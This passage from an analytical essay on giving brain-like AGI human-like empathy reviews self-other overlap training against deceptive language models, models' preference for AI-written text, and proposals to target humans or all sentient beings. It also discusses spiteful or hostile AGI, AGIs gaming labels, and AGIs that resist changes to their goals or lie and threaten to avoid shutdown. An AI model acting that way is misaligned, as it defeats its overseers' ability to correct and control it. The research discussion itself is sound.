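| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

These reductions are large, and in the two bigger models they carried over to new stories. General ability, measured on a standard test, fell slightly in those two models and not at all in Mistral. The starting rate seems to depend on the set-up, since the workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral.

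It is less clear that the training produced anything like empathy. A model whose goal is the expensive object will name the room containing it when recommending a room to itself. If training makes it answer Bob as it would answer itself, it will name the same room to Bob, which happens to be the honest answer. But if Bob wanted something irrelevant to the model's goal, a model that treated his request as its own might recommend whatever served that goal. The researchers checked whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob by asking where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95.2 per cent of the time. The training had therefore not erased the distinction, but the test covered beliefs and not wants.

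Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the real goal and earned a reward for luring a second agent to the false one. They then trained it to reduce the difference between its activations when the second agent was out of range and when the program artificially placed that agent nearby. After this training, the first agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, although the reward for deception was still in place.

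The "other" is a burglar with a human name in one experiment and a simulated agent in the other. The researchers replaced Bob with Oliver to see whether the effect depended on the name, but they did not replace him with an AI. They also did not compare overlap with humans to overlap with AIs, and nobody else appears to have made that comparison. Researchers could do it fairly easily by training one copy of a model on pairs about Bob and another on pairs about an AI assistant, then testing whether each copy was honest with both.

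They suggest that future work use the "user" marker for the other and the "assistant" marker for the self. That would cover far more conversations than stories about Bob do, but the user is whoever sends the messages, and that may be another program.

### Whether the overlap would last

Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* names Carauleanu among those who expect too much from overlap. In a discussion of an earlier talk by Carauleanu, Byrnes gave a numerical example of his argument about unlearning. Suppose a learner expects a value of 10 from eating a cookie and, because of overlap, a value of 2 when Joe is about to eat one. When Joe eats it, the learner receives nothing. If each correction halves the error, the value the learner expects from Joe's cookie falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

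Carauleanu agreed that this incentive exists but noted that people don't seem to unlearn their empathy completely. He suggested that a brain may tolerate some risk when the stakes are low, so that a small chance of a reward outweighs a small error. Byrnes found this unconvincing because the learner has no real doubt about whose cookie it is. The two largely agreed on what to do next. Carauleanu thought the brain probably has special mechanisms that protect the overlap, and Byrnes wanted researchers to find them. Carauleanu also said that overlap alone would not be enough because other incentives could still override it.

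The language-model results don't settle this dispute. Researchers trained those models for about an hour and then tested them without further training, so the models had no chance to unlearn anything. The simulated agent is a better test, since it kept receiving the reward for deception during the overlap training. But the researchers applied the overlap loss throughout those 10,000 episodes, which would have corrected the agent whenever it began to unlearn the overlap. A brain-like AGI that never stops learning might need the same correction for as long as it runs. Its code would then have to identify the "other" correctly in every new situation, without a researcher to write the pairs.

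### A preference for AI-written text

Language models may already favour AIs over humans in one way that nobody intended. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an early version of a study that Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, reports that models prefer text written by models. In the published study, five models each chose between a human-written and a model-written description of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models had produced the model-written descriptions, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

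Every model chose model-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people picked them 36 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents with economic power could discriminate against humans in general. For example, a purchasing agent might pass over a small business whose owner wrote her own advertisements.

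Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published data to see whether models particularly like their own prose. He treated the share of choices $y_{ij}$ that model $j$ gave to text by model $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, $a_i$ is how attractive everybody finds the writer's text, $b_j$ is how much the chooser likes model text in general, $e_{ij}$ is noise, and $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here) is the extra preference when the writer and the chooser are the same model. Across all three kinds of item, this extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data could almost certainly have revealed a preference of 5 points but not one of 2 or 3. The models therefore seem to share a taste for AI-written text without much loyalty to themselves.

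Some choices also had little to do with the writing. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose whichever text came second about nine times in ten. Llama 3.1 picked the first text 92 per cent of the time for one set of product descriptions. Presenting each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either writer, but it can hide a real preference by pulling the result towards 50 per cent.

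Even a strong preference of this kind is weak evidence that a model cares about AIs. The models chose between two descriptions of the same toaster or film, and their choice made no AI better or worse off. In Byrnes's terms, nothing in the choice corresponds to the conspecific flag or to another being's apparent pleasure. Familiarity could explain much of the preference. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. He also cites a study in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced a model's preference for its own answer by a third to a half.

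Models that don't prefer their own text could still be loyal to AIs as a group, since such loyalty could also produce a taste that all models share. But an experiment on writing can't separate loyalty from style. A more direct experiment would give models the same text each time, such as a plea for help, and change only whether it is attributed to a human or an AI.

The models Laurito tested, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. Current models may have different preferences, particularly if their developers have trained them to avoid the more recognisable features of AI prose.

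### Whose "we" a language model continues

In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), Hu and colleagues tested 56 language models directly for bias between groups. They had each model complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", collected two thousand sentences per model, and classified them as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a model as showing in-group solidarity if its "we" sentences were more likely to be positive than its "they" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "they" sentences were more likely to be negative. All but four models showed solidarity, and all but six showed hostility.

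This is good evidence that the models had picked up a human habit, but it doesn't show whether they would favour humans or AIs. People wrote nearly all the text that such models first learned from, so "we" in that text usually means a family, a team or a nation. A model that completes "We are" with praise is continuing what a person might have written, and doesn't necessarily count itself as part of the group.

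The same text could affect a brain-like AGI differently depending on whom the AGI takes "we" to mean. If it learned to associate "we" with humans, human writing might help it treat people as friends, though it could also learn people's hostility towards one another. If it decided that "we" meant AIs, it could learn hostility towards humans from every hostile sentence about "them". Experimenters could begin to test for this by replacing the pronouns with "humans" and "AIs", but a model that writes politely about both might still help one before the other. They would learn more from a version of the vat experiment in which a human and an AI are trapped at equal distances from the agent's route and the agent has time to free only one of them.

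## Two proposals for the target: humans only, or all sentient beings

Designers can't name the individuals that a brain-like AGI should empathize with in every situation it will meet, so they would have to give its empathy circuit a more general target. Byrnes would aim it at people but not animals. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, thinks companies should build an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning everything that can feel.

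### Byrnes's plan to tune an AGI to people

In *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a research group that already has a powerful brain-like AGI, indifferent to human welfare, and asks him what reward function to give it. The AGI would first need concepts of human emotions that its reward function can read. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch a lot of video, then having programmers find and label its learned concepts that stand for feelings.

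The AGI would also have to apply those concepts to the target, which here means any person it notices or thinks about. Designers would use ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces, speech and similar cues instead of the human brain's crude detectors. As in Byrnes's circuit, the detections would train a predictor to recognise thoughts about people. Byrnes would also make attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself, which might offset the motive to look away from suffering.

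Humans' detectors seem to respond to charismatic animals as well as people, but Byrnes wouldn't copy that in an AGI. His gut feeling is that an AGI should be "specifically tuned to care about people, not animals". Animals would then fare well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly want this "when it's costless". He says the post's ideas need much more scrutiny.

The same tools could produce a narrower target. Byrnes mentions that designers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval the AGI wants. A company could similarly tune the AGI's sympathy to its own staff, or a government to its own citizens. The method works equally well for any group that a classifier can recognise.

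### Hard cases for a detector of people

The learned predictor would have to cover people whom the AGI knows only through text. A thought experiment in Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) suggests it could. An all-powerful being called Omega offers to prevent 100,000 HIV infections if Byrnes lets it put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye. He accepts. The deals get worse each day, and by day ten Omega is offering a bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He refuses, although he could never see or hear these aliens and supposes that they have no faces and communicate by gurgling.

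If Byrnes is right about the human detectors, concern that began with faces and voices can extend to beings known only by description, including aliens. An AGI could then care about people it knows only through text, but it would be harder to limit its concern to humans. If it generalised as Byrnes does, it might also sympathise with any chatbot that described its feelings.

Photographs set off a face detector when nobody is there. The AGI should care if the photograph shows a hostage, but not if a program invented the face. Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East saw realistic images as alive until a gradual cultural shift between about 1300 and 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. Religious doctrine could explain this without any difference in gut reactions, but if Byrnes is right, the same innate detectors led to different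 targets in different cultures. An AGI that learned about people from video would have a similar problem from the start, because its detectors would respond to an actor pretending to grieve and to a computer-generated crowd.

Avatars can cause the circuit to overlook people or mistake programs for them. A woman who joins a virtual meeting as a cartoon fox with a distorted voice might not register as a person, while a sales program with a lifelike face would. Designers could add a detector for synthetic media and exclude whatever it caught, but this would also exclude a man who has lost his voice and speaks through a synthesiser.

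AIs that deliberately imitate people are harder to deal with, because they can adapt. Any company that stood to gain from the AGI's sympathy would have a reason to make its software seem human, and could keep trying new versions until one passed the detector.

Better detection can't settle whether an uploaded mind, meaning a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, should count as a target. Byrnes wants people to be free to upload themselves, and presumably he would want the AGI to go on caring about them afterwards. An upload has no face or voice unless software supplies one. If the AGI counts uploads because they think and feel as people do, it needs a reason to exclude a brain-like AGI, whose algorithms also resemble the brain's. One possible reason is that the upload used to be a human being. But a face detector can't detect whether something used to be human, so the designers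 would have to define "person" before they could train anything to recognise one.

### Whether to keep correcting the labels

Designers could correct the AGI's labels as hard cases came up, but Byrnes thinks this leads to a "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A brain-like AGI has to keep learning how the world works, or it would be of little use. Its designers could choose whether its gut reactions, including its reaction that something is a person, also keep changing, but both choices have a serious drawback.

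If the reactions keep changing, they fit the labels more and more closely, mistakes included. Suppose staff review the AGI's decisions and mark which of the beings it dealt with were people. The AGI learns what makes the staff write "person". At first that is mostly people, but later it may be whatever deceives or pressures the staff. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a similar example, in which an AI rewarded according to human signals of happiness and distress can score higher by forcing people to send happy signals, or by altering the people. An AGI whose label came from a face detector could fill a warehouse with screens of smiling faces. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises for it. New technology makes the problem worse by introducing things the labels were never designed to cover.

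Freezing the reactions would stop the AGI from learning to exploit the labels, but the labels would go out of date. Suppose the designers froze them when nearly everyone who phoned the AGI was human. Years later, when most callers were programs, it would still react to every caller as if to a person. It might have no reaction to uploads. Byrnes thinks a human faced with a new kind of being would keep consulting their social instincts until they arrived at some feeling about it. An AGI with frozen reactions might form a new concept with no feeling attached, and be indifferent to everything the concept covered.

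A commenter on the essay was less worried, because language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a similar point in a footnote, where he argues that science-fiction scenarios are not really unfamiliar to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them.

Human brains may have a partial solution. In Byrnes's account, the predictor that recognises thoughts about people learns only when the senses detect somebody. At other times it still responds but does not change, so people don't gradually learn that betraying an absent friend is painless. An AGI's predictor could likewise update only when its detectors found a live person, although it would then also learn from a convincing fake.

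Mistakes could also become permanent under this arrangement. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, the brain gets no signal that the alarm is an error, and Byrnes notes that even thousands of harmless encounters may not remove it. In the same way, an AGI that had come to see some type of robot as a person might never stop seeing it that way.

Byrnes tentatively suggests letting the reactions keep changing, as they do in humans, and relying on the AGI's own foresight to protect the values it considers important. He would also prefer to postpone part of the problem by having the first AGI study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people, so that it does much of its work before the strangest new technologies exist. He concedes that hard thinking about philosophy could upset the AGI's concepts even then. Foresight also wouldn't help if the AGI had already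 settled on the wrong target, because it would use that foresight to keep the target.

### Sutskever's case for sentient life

Sutskever made his proposal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 25 November 2025 according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He said companies were fixated on self-improving AI, and that an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically" would be better. He thinks there is a case that it would also be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He compares this to human empathy for animals, which he thinks emerges because brains model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way.

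The essay *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad* reads Sutskever's idea as a scientific prediction that a truly intelligent AI will come to care about sentient beings, rather than as a moral recommendation. The transcript supports that reading only in part. Sutskever calls empathy an emergent property, but he also presents such an AI as something companies should aspire to build, and says that getting the first such systems to care about sentient life "needs to be achieved".

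Sutskever's premise that the AI will be sentient is disputed. He had earlier suggested on Twitter that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious". The Independent's *Artificial Intelligence networks may already be 'slightly conscious', claims expert* quotes a reply from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who said this was true in the sense that a large field of wheat may be "slightly pasta". *Only what is alive can be conscious* describes a prize-winning essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. Even if Seth is right, an AI might still use its model of itself to understand others, since that doesn't obviously require consciousness, but it could end up caring about many programs that feel nothing.

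The step from modelling others to caring about them is weaker still. It resembles Millidge's view that empathy arises by itself in a learning brain, which Byrnes rejects. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, a reader describes coming from behind to win a strategy game and chuckling with glee while vividly imagining the opponent's dismay. The reader models the opponent's feelings well but takes pleasure in them rather than caring about the opponent.

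Sutskever also told Patel that he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution built social desires into the brain. He had wondered whether the genome rewards activity at a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Byrnes's circuit is an attempt to provide such a hypothesis, and an AI that cared about all sentient life would probably need something that serves the same function.

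A circuit that targets all sentient beings would also need a way to recognise sentience. Byrnes's proposal has an advantage here because engineers have plenty of labelled examples of human faces, while nobody can supply an agreed set of sentient and non-sentient AIs to train a detector on. Sutskever's approach might avoid the need for labels if the AI judged other beings by their resemblance to itself, but the AI might then care most about other AIs.

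### Humans as 0.8 per cent of the total

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, first trillions of them and later quadrillions. If the goal is some kind of human control over the future, he said, care for sentient life may be the wrong criterion. We can put numbers on this. With $N_H$ humans and $N_A$ AIs, and with each AI counting for $w$ times as much as a human, the human share of the total is

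$$\frac{N_H}{N_H + w N_A}$$

If 8 billion humans and 1 trillion AIs have equal weight, the human share is 8/1,008, or about 0.8 per cent. With a quadrillion AIs, it falls to 0.0008 per cent. Animals alone could also make humans a minority. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions the torture of "hundreds of billions" of animals, and 200 billion animals at equal weight would reduce the human share to 3.8 per cent.

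The result depends heavily on $w$ and on what counts as one AI. The table keeps 8 billion humans and 1 trillion running AIs.

| How much each AI counts | Human share | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a human | 0.8% | Every running copy is a separate being that feels as much as a person |
| Ten times as much | 0.08% | AIs feel more intensely, or faster thinking means more experience |
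| One tenth as much | 7.4% | The chance that AIs feel anything is 10%, and concern should shrink in proportion |
| One hundredth as much | 44% | The same, with a 1% chance |
| 1/125 as much | 50% | Humans are entitled to half as a group, and the weight of each AI falls as AIs multiply |
| Copies of a model count as one being (1,000 models) | Over 99.99% | Identical programs share one set of feelings |
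| Not at all | 100% | Only living things can feel |

Discounting for doubt, a common way to deal with uncertainty, can mislead here. If the AIs are all similar, probably either all of them feel or none do. The true share would then be 0.8 or 100 per cent, so 7.4 per cent would be wrong either way. Counting copies as one being has a different weakness. In the interview, Patel imagines copies of one model that learn different jobs and then pool what they learn. They would stop being identical as soon as they started work, and it's hard to say whether a thousand of them would be one being or a thousand.

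Humans would not be guaranteed even 0.8 per cent of what the AGI had to give. An AGI that simply added up welfare would approve any plan whose gains exceeded its losses. At equal weight, it would accept a loss of 100 units for every human if every AI gained one unit, because the AIs would gain 1 trillion units in total and the humans would lose 800 billion. It would refuse only if each human lost more than 125 units. It could also raise the total by creating new AIs that took few resources to run and were easy to please. Byrnes fears that sympathy by itself would push an AGI in this direction and could end with humans dead and the universe full of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A rule that counted only beings who already existed would remove the incentive to create new AIs, but humans would still have only 0.8 per cent of the total weight.

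A circuit like Byrnes's might not add up everyone's welfare or weight everyone equally, since its response depends on whom the AGI is thinking about and how important they seem. If the AGI worked mostly with other AIs and depended on them for its projects, it could think about humans less and see them as less important. If it spent most of its time with people, they could count for far more than 0.8 per cent. The arithmetic is therefore a better guide to an AGI that reasons impartially about welfare than to one that follows its feelings.

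A humans-only target would only partly solve the problem of AIs outnumbering humans, because the detector might mistake some AIs for people. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and a trillion AIs, and the detector recognises 99 per cent of the humans and mistakes only 1 per cent of the AIs for people. It would then accept 7.92 billion humans and 10 billion AIs, so humans would make up 44 per cent of the AGI's targets. For humans to make up 99 per cent, the detector could accept no more than about one AI in 12,500. A detector may be that accurate with ordinary software, but probably not with AIs that were trying to pass as human.

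Sutskever conceded to Patel that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he thought it had merit and belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He would also like a cap on the power of the most powerful AI, though he wasn't sure how to impose one. If a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even something as sensible as care for sentient life, he said, "we might not like the results". A cap would help under either proposal, because an AGI that couldn't override human decisions could do less damage with a badly chosen target.

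### Leaving animals and AIs to human preference

Under Byrnes's plan, animals and AIs would get whatever protection people wanted them to have. One argument for this is that it keeps people in charge, which was Patel's concern. Robert Long, who works on the moral status of AI at Eleos AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that if people are too sympathetic to AIs, they may rush to "liberate" systems in ways that make them harder to control. An AGI with the same sympathies could do this faster and on a larger scale.

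Human preferences also change, and an AGI that served them could change its behaviour to match. Byrnes notes that someone who sees bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends care. Fixing one theory of sentience in an AGI's reward function could prevent that sort of growth.

It may also be easier to widen a narrow target than to narrow a wide one. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that an AGI with desires about the distant future will, by default, resist having them changed. An AGI that cared about a trillion AIs would have a strong motive to stop its designers from changing that. If people decided to protect octopuses, an AGI that cared only about people could help without any change to its circuit.

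Critics of Byrnes's plan can cite his own writing. *Social drives 1* suggests that sympathy should, in some sense, apply to exactly the beings whose interests matter morally, and he doesn't claim that only humans qualify. In a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he gives two examples of very bad philosophical errors: believing that slavery is fine, and believing that it's fine to torture hundreds of billions of animals. Yet an AGI that deferred to human preferences about animals would not itself object to that torture if people were content with it.

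A commenter on the same essay points out that people have often been content while others suffered. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day, and few people today have moral objections to eating meat. Byrnes plausibly expects people to want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice, but animals have most often needed protection when it did. An AGI could help by reducing the sacrifice, for example with meat grown from cells, but it could do little for animals wherever people still preferred the old practices.

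AIs are in a different position because the people who decide how to treat them may profit from their work. Long also warned that people who are too dismissive may exploit sentient beings without meaning to. Human preference also wouldn't reliably keep AIs under control. If more people came to think chatbots were sentient, they might ask the AGI to liberate AIs. An AGI that cared only about people would have no particular reason to refuse unless it thought people would suffer as a result.

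I think the stronger argument for starting with humans is practical. Engineers know roughly how to detect people, and a mistake about sentience could leave humans with almost no weight. But that argument depends on people's preferences being their own. Kanwal and Tran, who propose an approach called Constructive Alignment, argue that AI systems increasingly shape what people value, so designers shouldn't treat human preferences as fixed. An AGI that wanted people to be happy would notice that some were distressed about farm animals. It could relieve their distress by improving the farms or by persuading people to stop caring, which might well be easier.

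## Removing the enemy setting, and what happens if it stays

An AGI with Byrnes's circuit can treat a target as an enemy and find that person's pain rewarding, so choosing whom it responds to does not ensure that it wishes them well. Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave out this reaction, along with the related urge to pick fights.

### Holding the parameter positive

The simplest method, given in a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives*, is to keep the friend–enemy parameter above zero at all times. Some people could still matter more to the AGI than others, but it would never enjoy anyone's suffering. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would both disappear. Byrnes suspects that the friendly and hostile reactions depend on different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which would make them easier to separate. In *Two paths forward* he suggests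 that designers might turn compassion up beyond the human range and spite down to zero, though he warns that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

One worry is that an AGI without spite would be unable to stand up to bullies. Byrnes replies that it could fight them out of sympathy for their victims, using ordinary reasoning to work out what would stop the bullies. For example, a parent can pull one child off another without wanting either of them hurt.

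That reply assumes that the victim's pain outweighs the bullies' fun. With the parameter fixed at 0.9, the AGI loses 0.72 from a victim whose state is −0.8 and gains 0.45 from each of two bullies whose state is +0.5. If the circuit adds these effects together, the AGI has a net gain of 0.18. It would object only if it thought of future victims or had some other motive. People avoid this partly by ceasing to treat the bully as a friend. Designers could let the parameter fall to zero but no lower, so that the AGI ignored a bully's pleasure. But it would also ignore the bully's pain, and would then feel no aversion to using more force than it needed.

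Byrnes has a different doubt, which is that an AGI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people, because the circuit reads other people's feelings through predictors that learned from the observer's own. The AGI might think someone gloating over a rival's injury was just cheerful. It could still learn from observation what such people tend to do. The circuit also only has to detect whether someone is pleased or displeased, and the AGI would have felt pleasure for other reasons. So the problem may be smaller than it seems, but nobody knows how much reading one emotion depends on having felt the others.

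Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training. But the AGI could learn to want people to suffer during that period, and might act on the desire before it faded. His alternative is to leave spite out and have programmers label the AGI's concepts of feelings directly, so that it doesn't need to have each feeling itself. He says "Maybe!" to whether fixing the parameter is a good idea overall.

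### An indifferent AGI and a hostile one

If the conspecific flag never turns on for humans, a powerful AGI will be indifferent to them. Byrnes compares this to the way most people regard bacteria. Someone who disinfects a kitchen wants a clean worktop and doesn't hate the bacteria. An AGI could similarly displace people because it wanted the land and energy they use.

If the flag comes on and the parameter is negative, the AGI's reward depends on how people feel. The table applies the formula from the account of the circuit, with arousal at 1 and the parameter at 0.9 for a friend and −0.5 for an enemy. It is based on the assumption that the dead, who feel nothing, bring no reward or penalty.

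| How the AGI registers a person | Person suffering (−0.8) | Person dead | Person happy (+0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not as a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As an enemy | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| As a friend | −0.72 | 0 | +0.72 |

The indifferent AGI has no preference among the three, so what it does depends on its other aims, and people could die out because they were in the way. The hostile AGI does best when people are alive and in pain. Killing them would end the reward, so it has a reason to keep them alive, prevent their escape and perhaps create more of them. Extinction would end suffering, whereas a hostile AGI could prolong suffering for as long as it kept running, with far more victims than the present population. Many people would rather die than be tortured without end, and in that sense this outcome is worse than extinction.

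The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center says it would prefer misaligned AIs to be "indifferent to us" rather than actively malicious, and warns that malicious ones could bring about something much worse than the destruction of all value. The agenda concerns language models, but its ranking of the two outcomes doesn't depend on the type of AI.

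Human rulers have shown the same difference. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss dictators who combined a hunger for power with sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. According to biographies they cite, Hitler had the slow hangings of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed and watched the film repeatedly. A ruler who only wanted to get rid of the plotters would not have needed the film. Althaus and Baumann argue that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and that a permanent world dictatorship would leave nobody to stop it. They also think that anyone who models an AI on the human brain should first understand the neuroscience of malevolence, to avoid reproducing malevolence in the AI.

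Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability and extremist ideology may explain the great atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do, and that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. In an AGI with a negative parameter, though, the reward function itself would link hostility to harm, so no one would have to infer that link from history.

Not every hostile AGI would keep captives. In Byrnes's account, an extremely negative parameter produces an urge to attack at once. An AGI with that urge might simply kill people, so a milder, more lasting hatred could be worse for its victims. A hostile AGI might also lose interest in people once they posed no threat, because thinking about them might then cause little arousal, and the reward for their suffering would shrink.

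An AI with no social drives is unlikely to end up in the hostile row of the table. If its reward depends only on a bank balance, nothing in its reward function responds to how anyone feels. It could cause great suffering as a side effect, or use suffering as a means, but it would not value suffering for its own sake. To give an AGI human-like sympathy, designers have to build a detector for people, an estimate of their feelings and a connection from that estimate to reward. A spiteful AGI needs the same parts with one sign reversed, so a nearly correct copy of human drives can do worse than no copy.

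The sign could go wrong in several ways. Designers might copy the human parameter whole, and the AGI might come to see its operators as rivals. A programmer might make a coding error. Fixing the parameter would not prevent every such error. If programmers swapped the labels for "pleased" and "distressed" while marking the AGI's learned concepts, it would register a friend's real state of −0.8 as +0.8 and receive a reward of 0.72 from the friend's pain. Tests would probably expose a complete swap within minutes, but a mistake that affected only some expressions or one group of people would be much easier to miss.

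How much this should worry a designer depends on how bad and how likely the hostile outcome is. Suppose extinction scores 0 and a good future scores 100, and that an AI without social drives would certainly lead to extinction. Suppose copying human drives gives a 50 per cent chance of a good future and a 1 per cent chance of a hostile one, and otherwise leads to extinction. If the hostile future scores −100, copying has an expected score of 49 and is worth trying. If it scores −10,000, the expected score is −50, and copying is worth trying only if the chance of hostility is below 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to copy the drives, because they differ on how bad a hostile future would be.

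In *Two paths forward*, however, Byrnes suggests that if an AGI did kill everyone, it might be better if that AGI had social instincts, because it would be more likely to carry some human values into the future. He adds that he hasn't thought about this much. The suggestion looks far less attractive if those instincts include spite.

### Conflict without spite

Fixing the parameter would not stop an AGI and its operators from wanting incompatible things. The operators might want to shut it down while it wanted to finish a task, or both might need the same electricity. Unless something else restrained it, the AGI might lie, threaten or kill to get its way, and it might hurt hostages to put pressure on people or another AI that cared about them. But the harm would be a means to something else, so the AGI would have no reason to continue once it had what it wanted, and it would accept an easier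 way of getting it.

Spite removes that limit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want. The definition covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as general ill will. A spiteful agent minds a fight less, because it counts the other side's losses as gains, and values victory more, because the loser is left with less.

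An invented example shows the effect on bargaining. Two agents can divide 100 units peacefully or fight. A fight destroys 40 units and gives each an even chance of winning the other 60, so each expects 30. If an agent gives weight $s$ to the other's losses, it will accept a share $x$ only if

$$x - s(100 - x) \ge 30 - 30s$$

The left side is what a deal is worth to it, and the right side is what a fight is worth. The last two columns of the table show how many units separate the best and worst deals both parties would accept.

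| Weight on the other's losses | Smallest acceptable share | Room for a deal if one side is spiteful | Room for a deal if both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 (only an even split) |
| 1.5 | 54 | 16 | No deal possible |

People could hope to placate a selfish AGI by giving it something it wanted. They would have to give up more to placate a spiteful one, and if it mainly wanted them to lose, they might have nothing to offer.

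Spite can benefit an agent, because others may hesitate to attack someone known to take revenge whatever the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that an AI known to lack spite might get worse deals from hostile competitors, but expects this effect to be small, because competitors may not know what motivates the AI or may already have committed to a course of action. An AGI with the parameter fixed could still punish an attacker when punishment was useful, though it would have to persuade others that it would do so.

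The same report describes how spite could arise in training even without a built-in setting for enemies. If developers keep whichever of several AIs scores highest, an AI gains as much from lowering its rivals' scores as from raising its own, and may come to value their failure. An AI that imitates people may copy their acts of revenge. Training can also fail to correct harsh punishment. Suppose every agent in a simulation cooperates because the others would punish a single betrayal forever. Because nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, and training never reveals that it is excessive.

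Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring each AI on its own results instead of its rank, replacing some winner-takes-all games, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of the examples. The charity is not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose training had otherwise failed, but thinks some take little enough effort to be worth trying. It adds that developers would sometimes want an AI to resist uncooperative agents, so they need a way to tell justified punishment from spite.

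For a brain-like AGI, much depends on whether a learned taste for beating people would last. Byrnes thinks the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward, so an AGI that had learned to enjoy blocking its rivals in a contest should lose the taste once blocking them no longer brought reward. The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned that motives formed early in training might harden into goals that the AI would then protect. Byrnes sees some risk of this too, noting in *Two paths forward* that an AGI could lock in its childhood desires more easily than a person could, because code is easier to alter than a brain. Designers who relied on unlearning would have to make sure it happened before the AGI could edit itself.

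An AGI's designers would have an advantage over anyone trying to spot a sadistic politician, because they could record the AGI's reward signal while it watched a person get hurt. Althaus and Baumann note that the most dangerous people have strong reasons to hide their traits and can lie on questionnaires, so they suggest looking for signs of pleasure in the brain when someone sees others in pain. Recording the AGI's reward signal would reveal a reversed sign in the circuit, but it might not reveal a learned wish to harm people, because the AGI could pursue a plan for years before the plan succeeded.

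Careful designers also can't control what others build. Byrnes expects competition to favour replacing "joyous, generous" AGIs with selfish and ruthless ones. That would be bad for people, but selfish AGIs would be closer to indifferent than to spiteful.

### Happiness by force

An AGI that could only wish people well might still do terrible things to them. Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would try to maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He calls this "not the worst possible future", but says he wants people to be able to live a normal life, or a radically different one, if they choose.

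*Social drives 1* describes the same pull in humans. Sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into an experience machine (an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences in place of real life), even if the person objects. It also gives them some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into someone's drink, or to end a struggle that the person finds meaningful. Byrnes thinks it helped to motivate lobotomies. In each case the circuit responds to how someone feels, and a refusal affects it only through the displeasure that comes with refusing, which disappears once the treatment works.

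According to Byrnes, Approval Reward is what usually stops people. People who want others to think well of them learn to respect others' preferences and follow social norms, and they come to take pride in being that kind of person. He would therefore give an AGI both rewards. Fixing the parameter at a positive value would preserve both.

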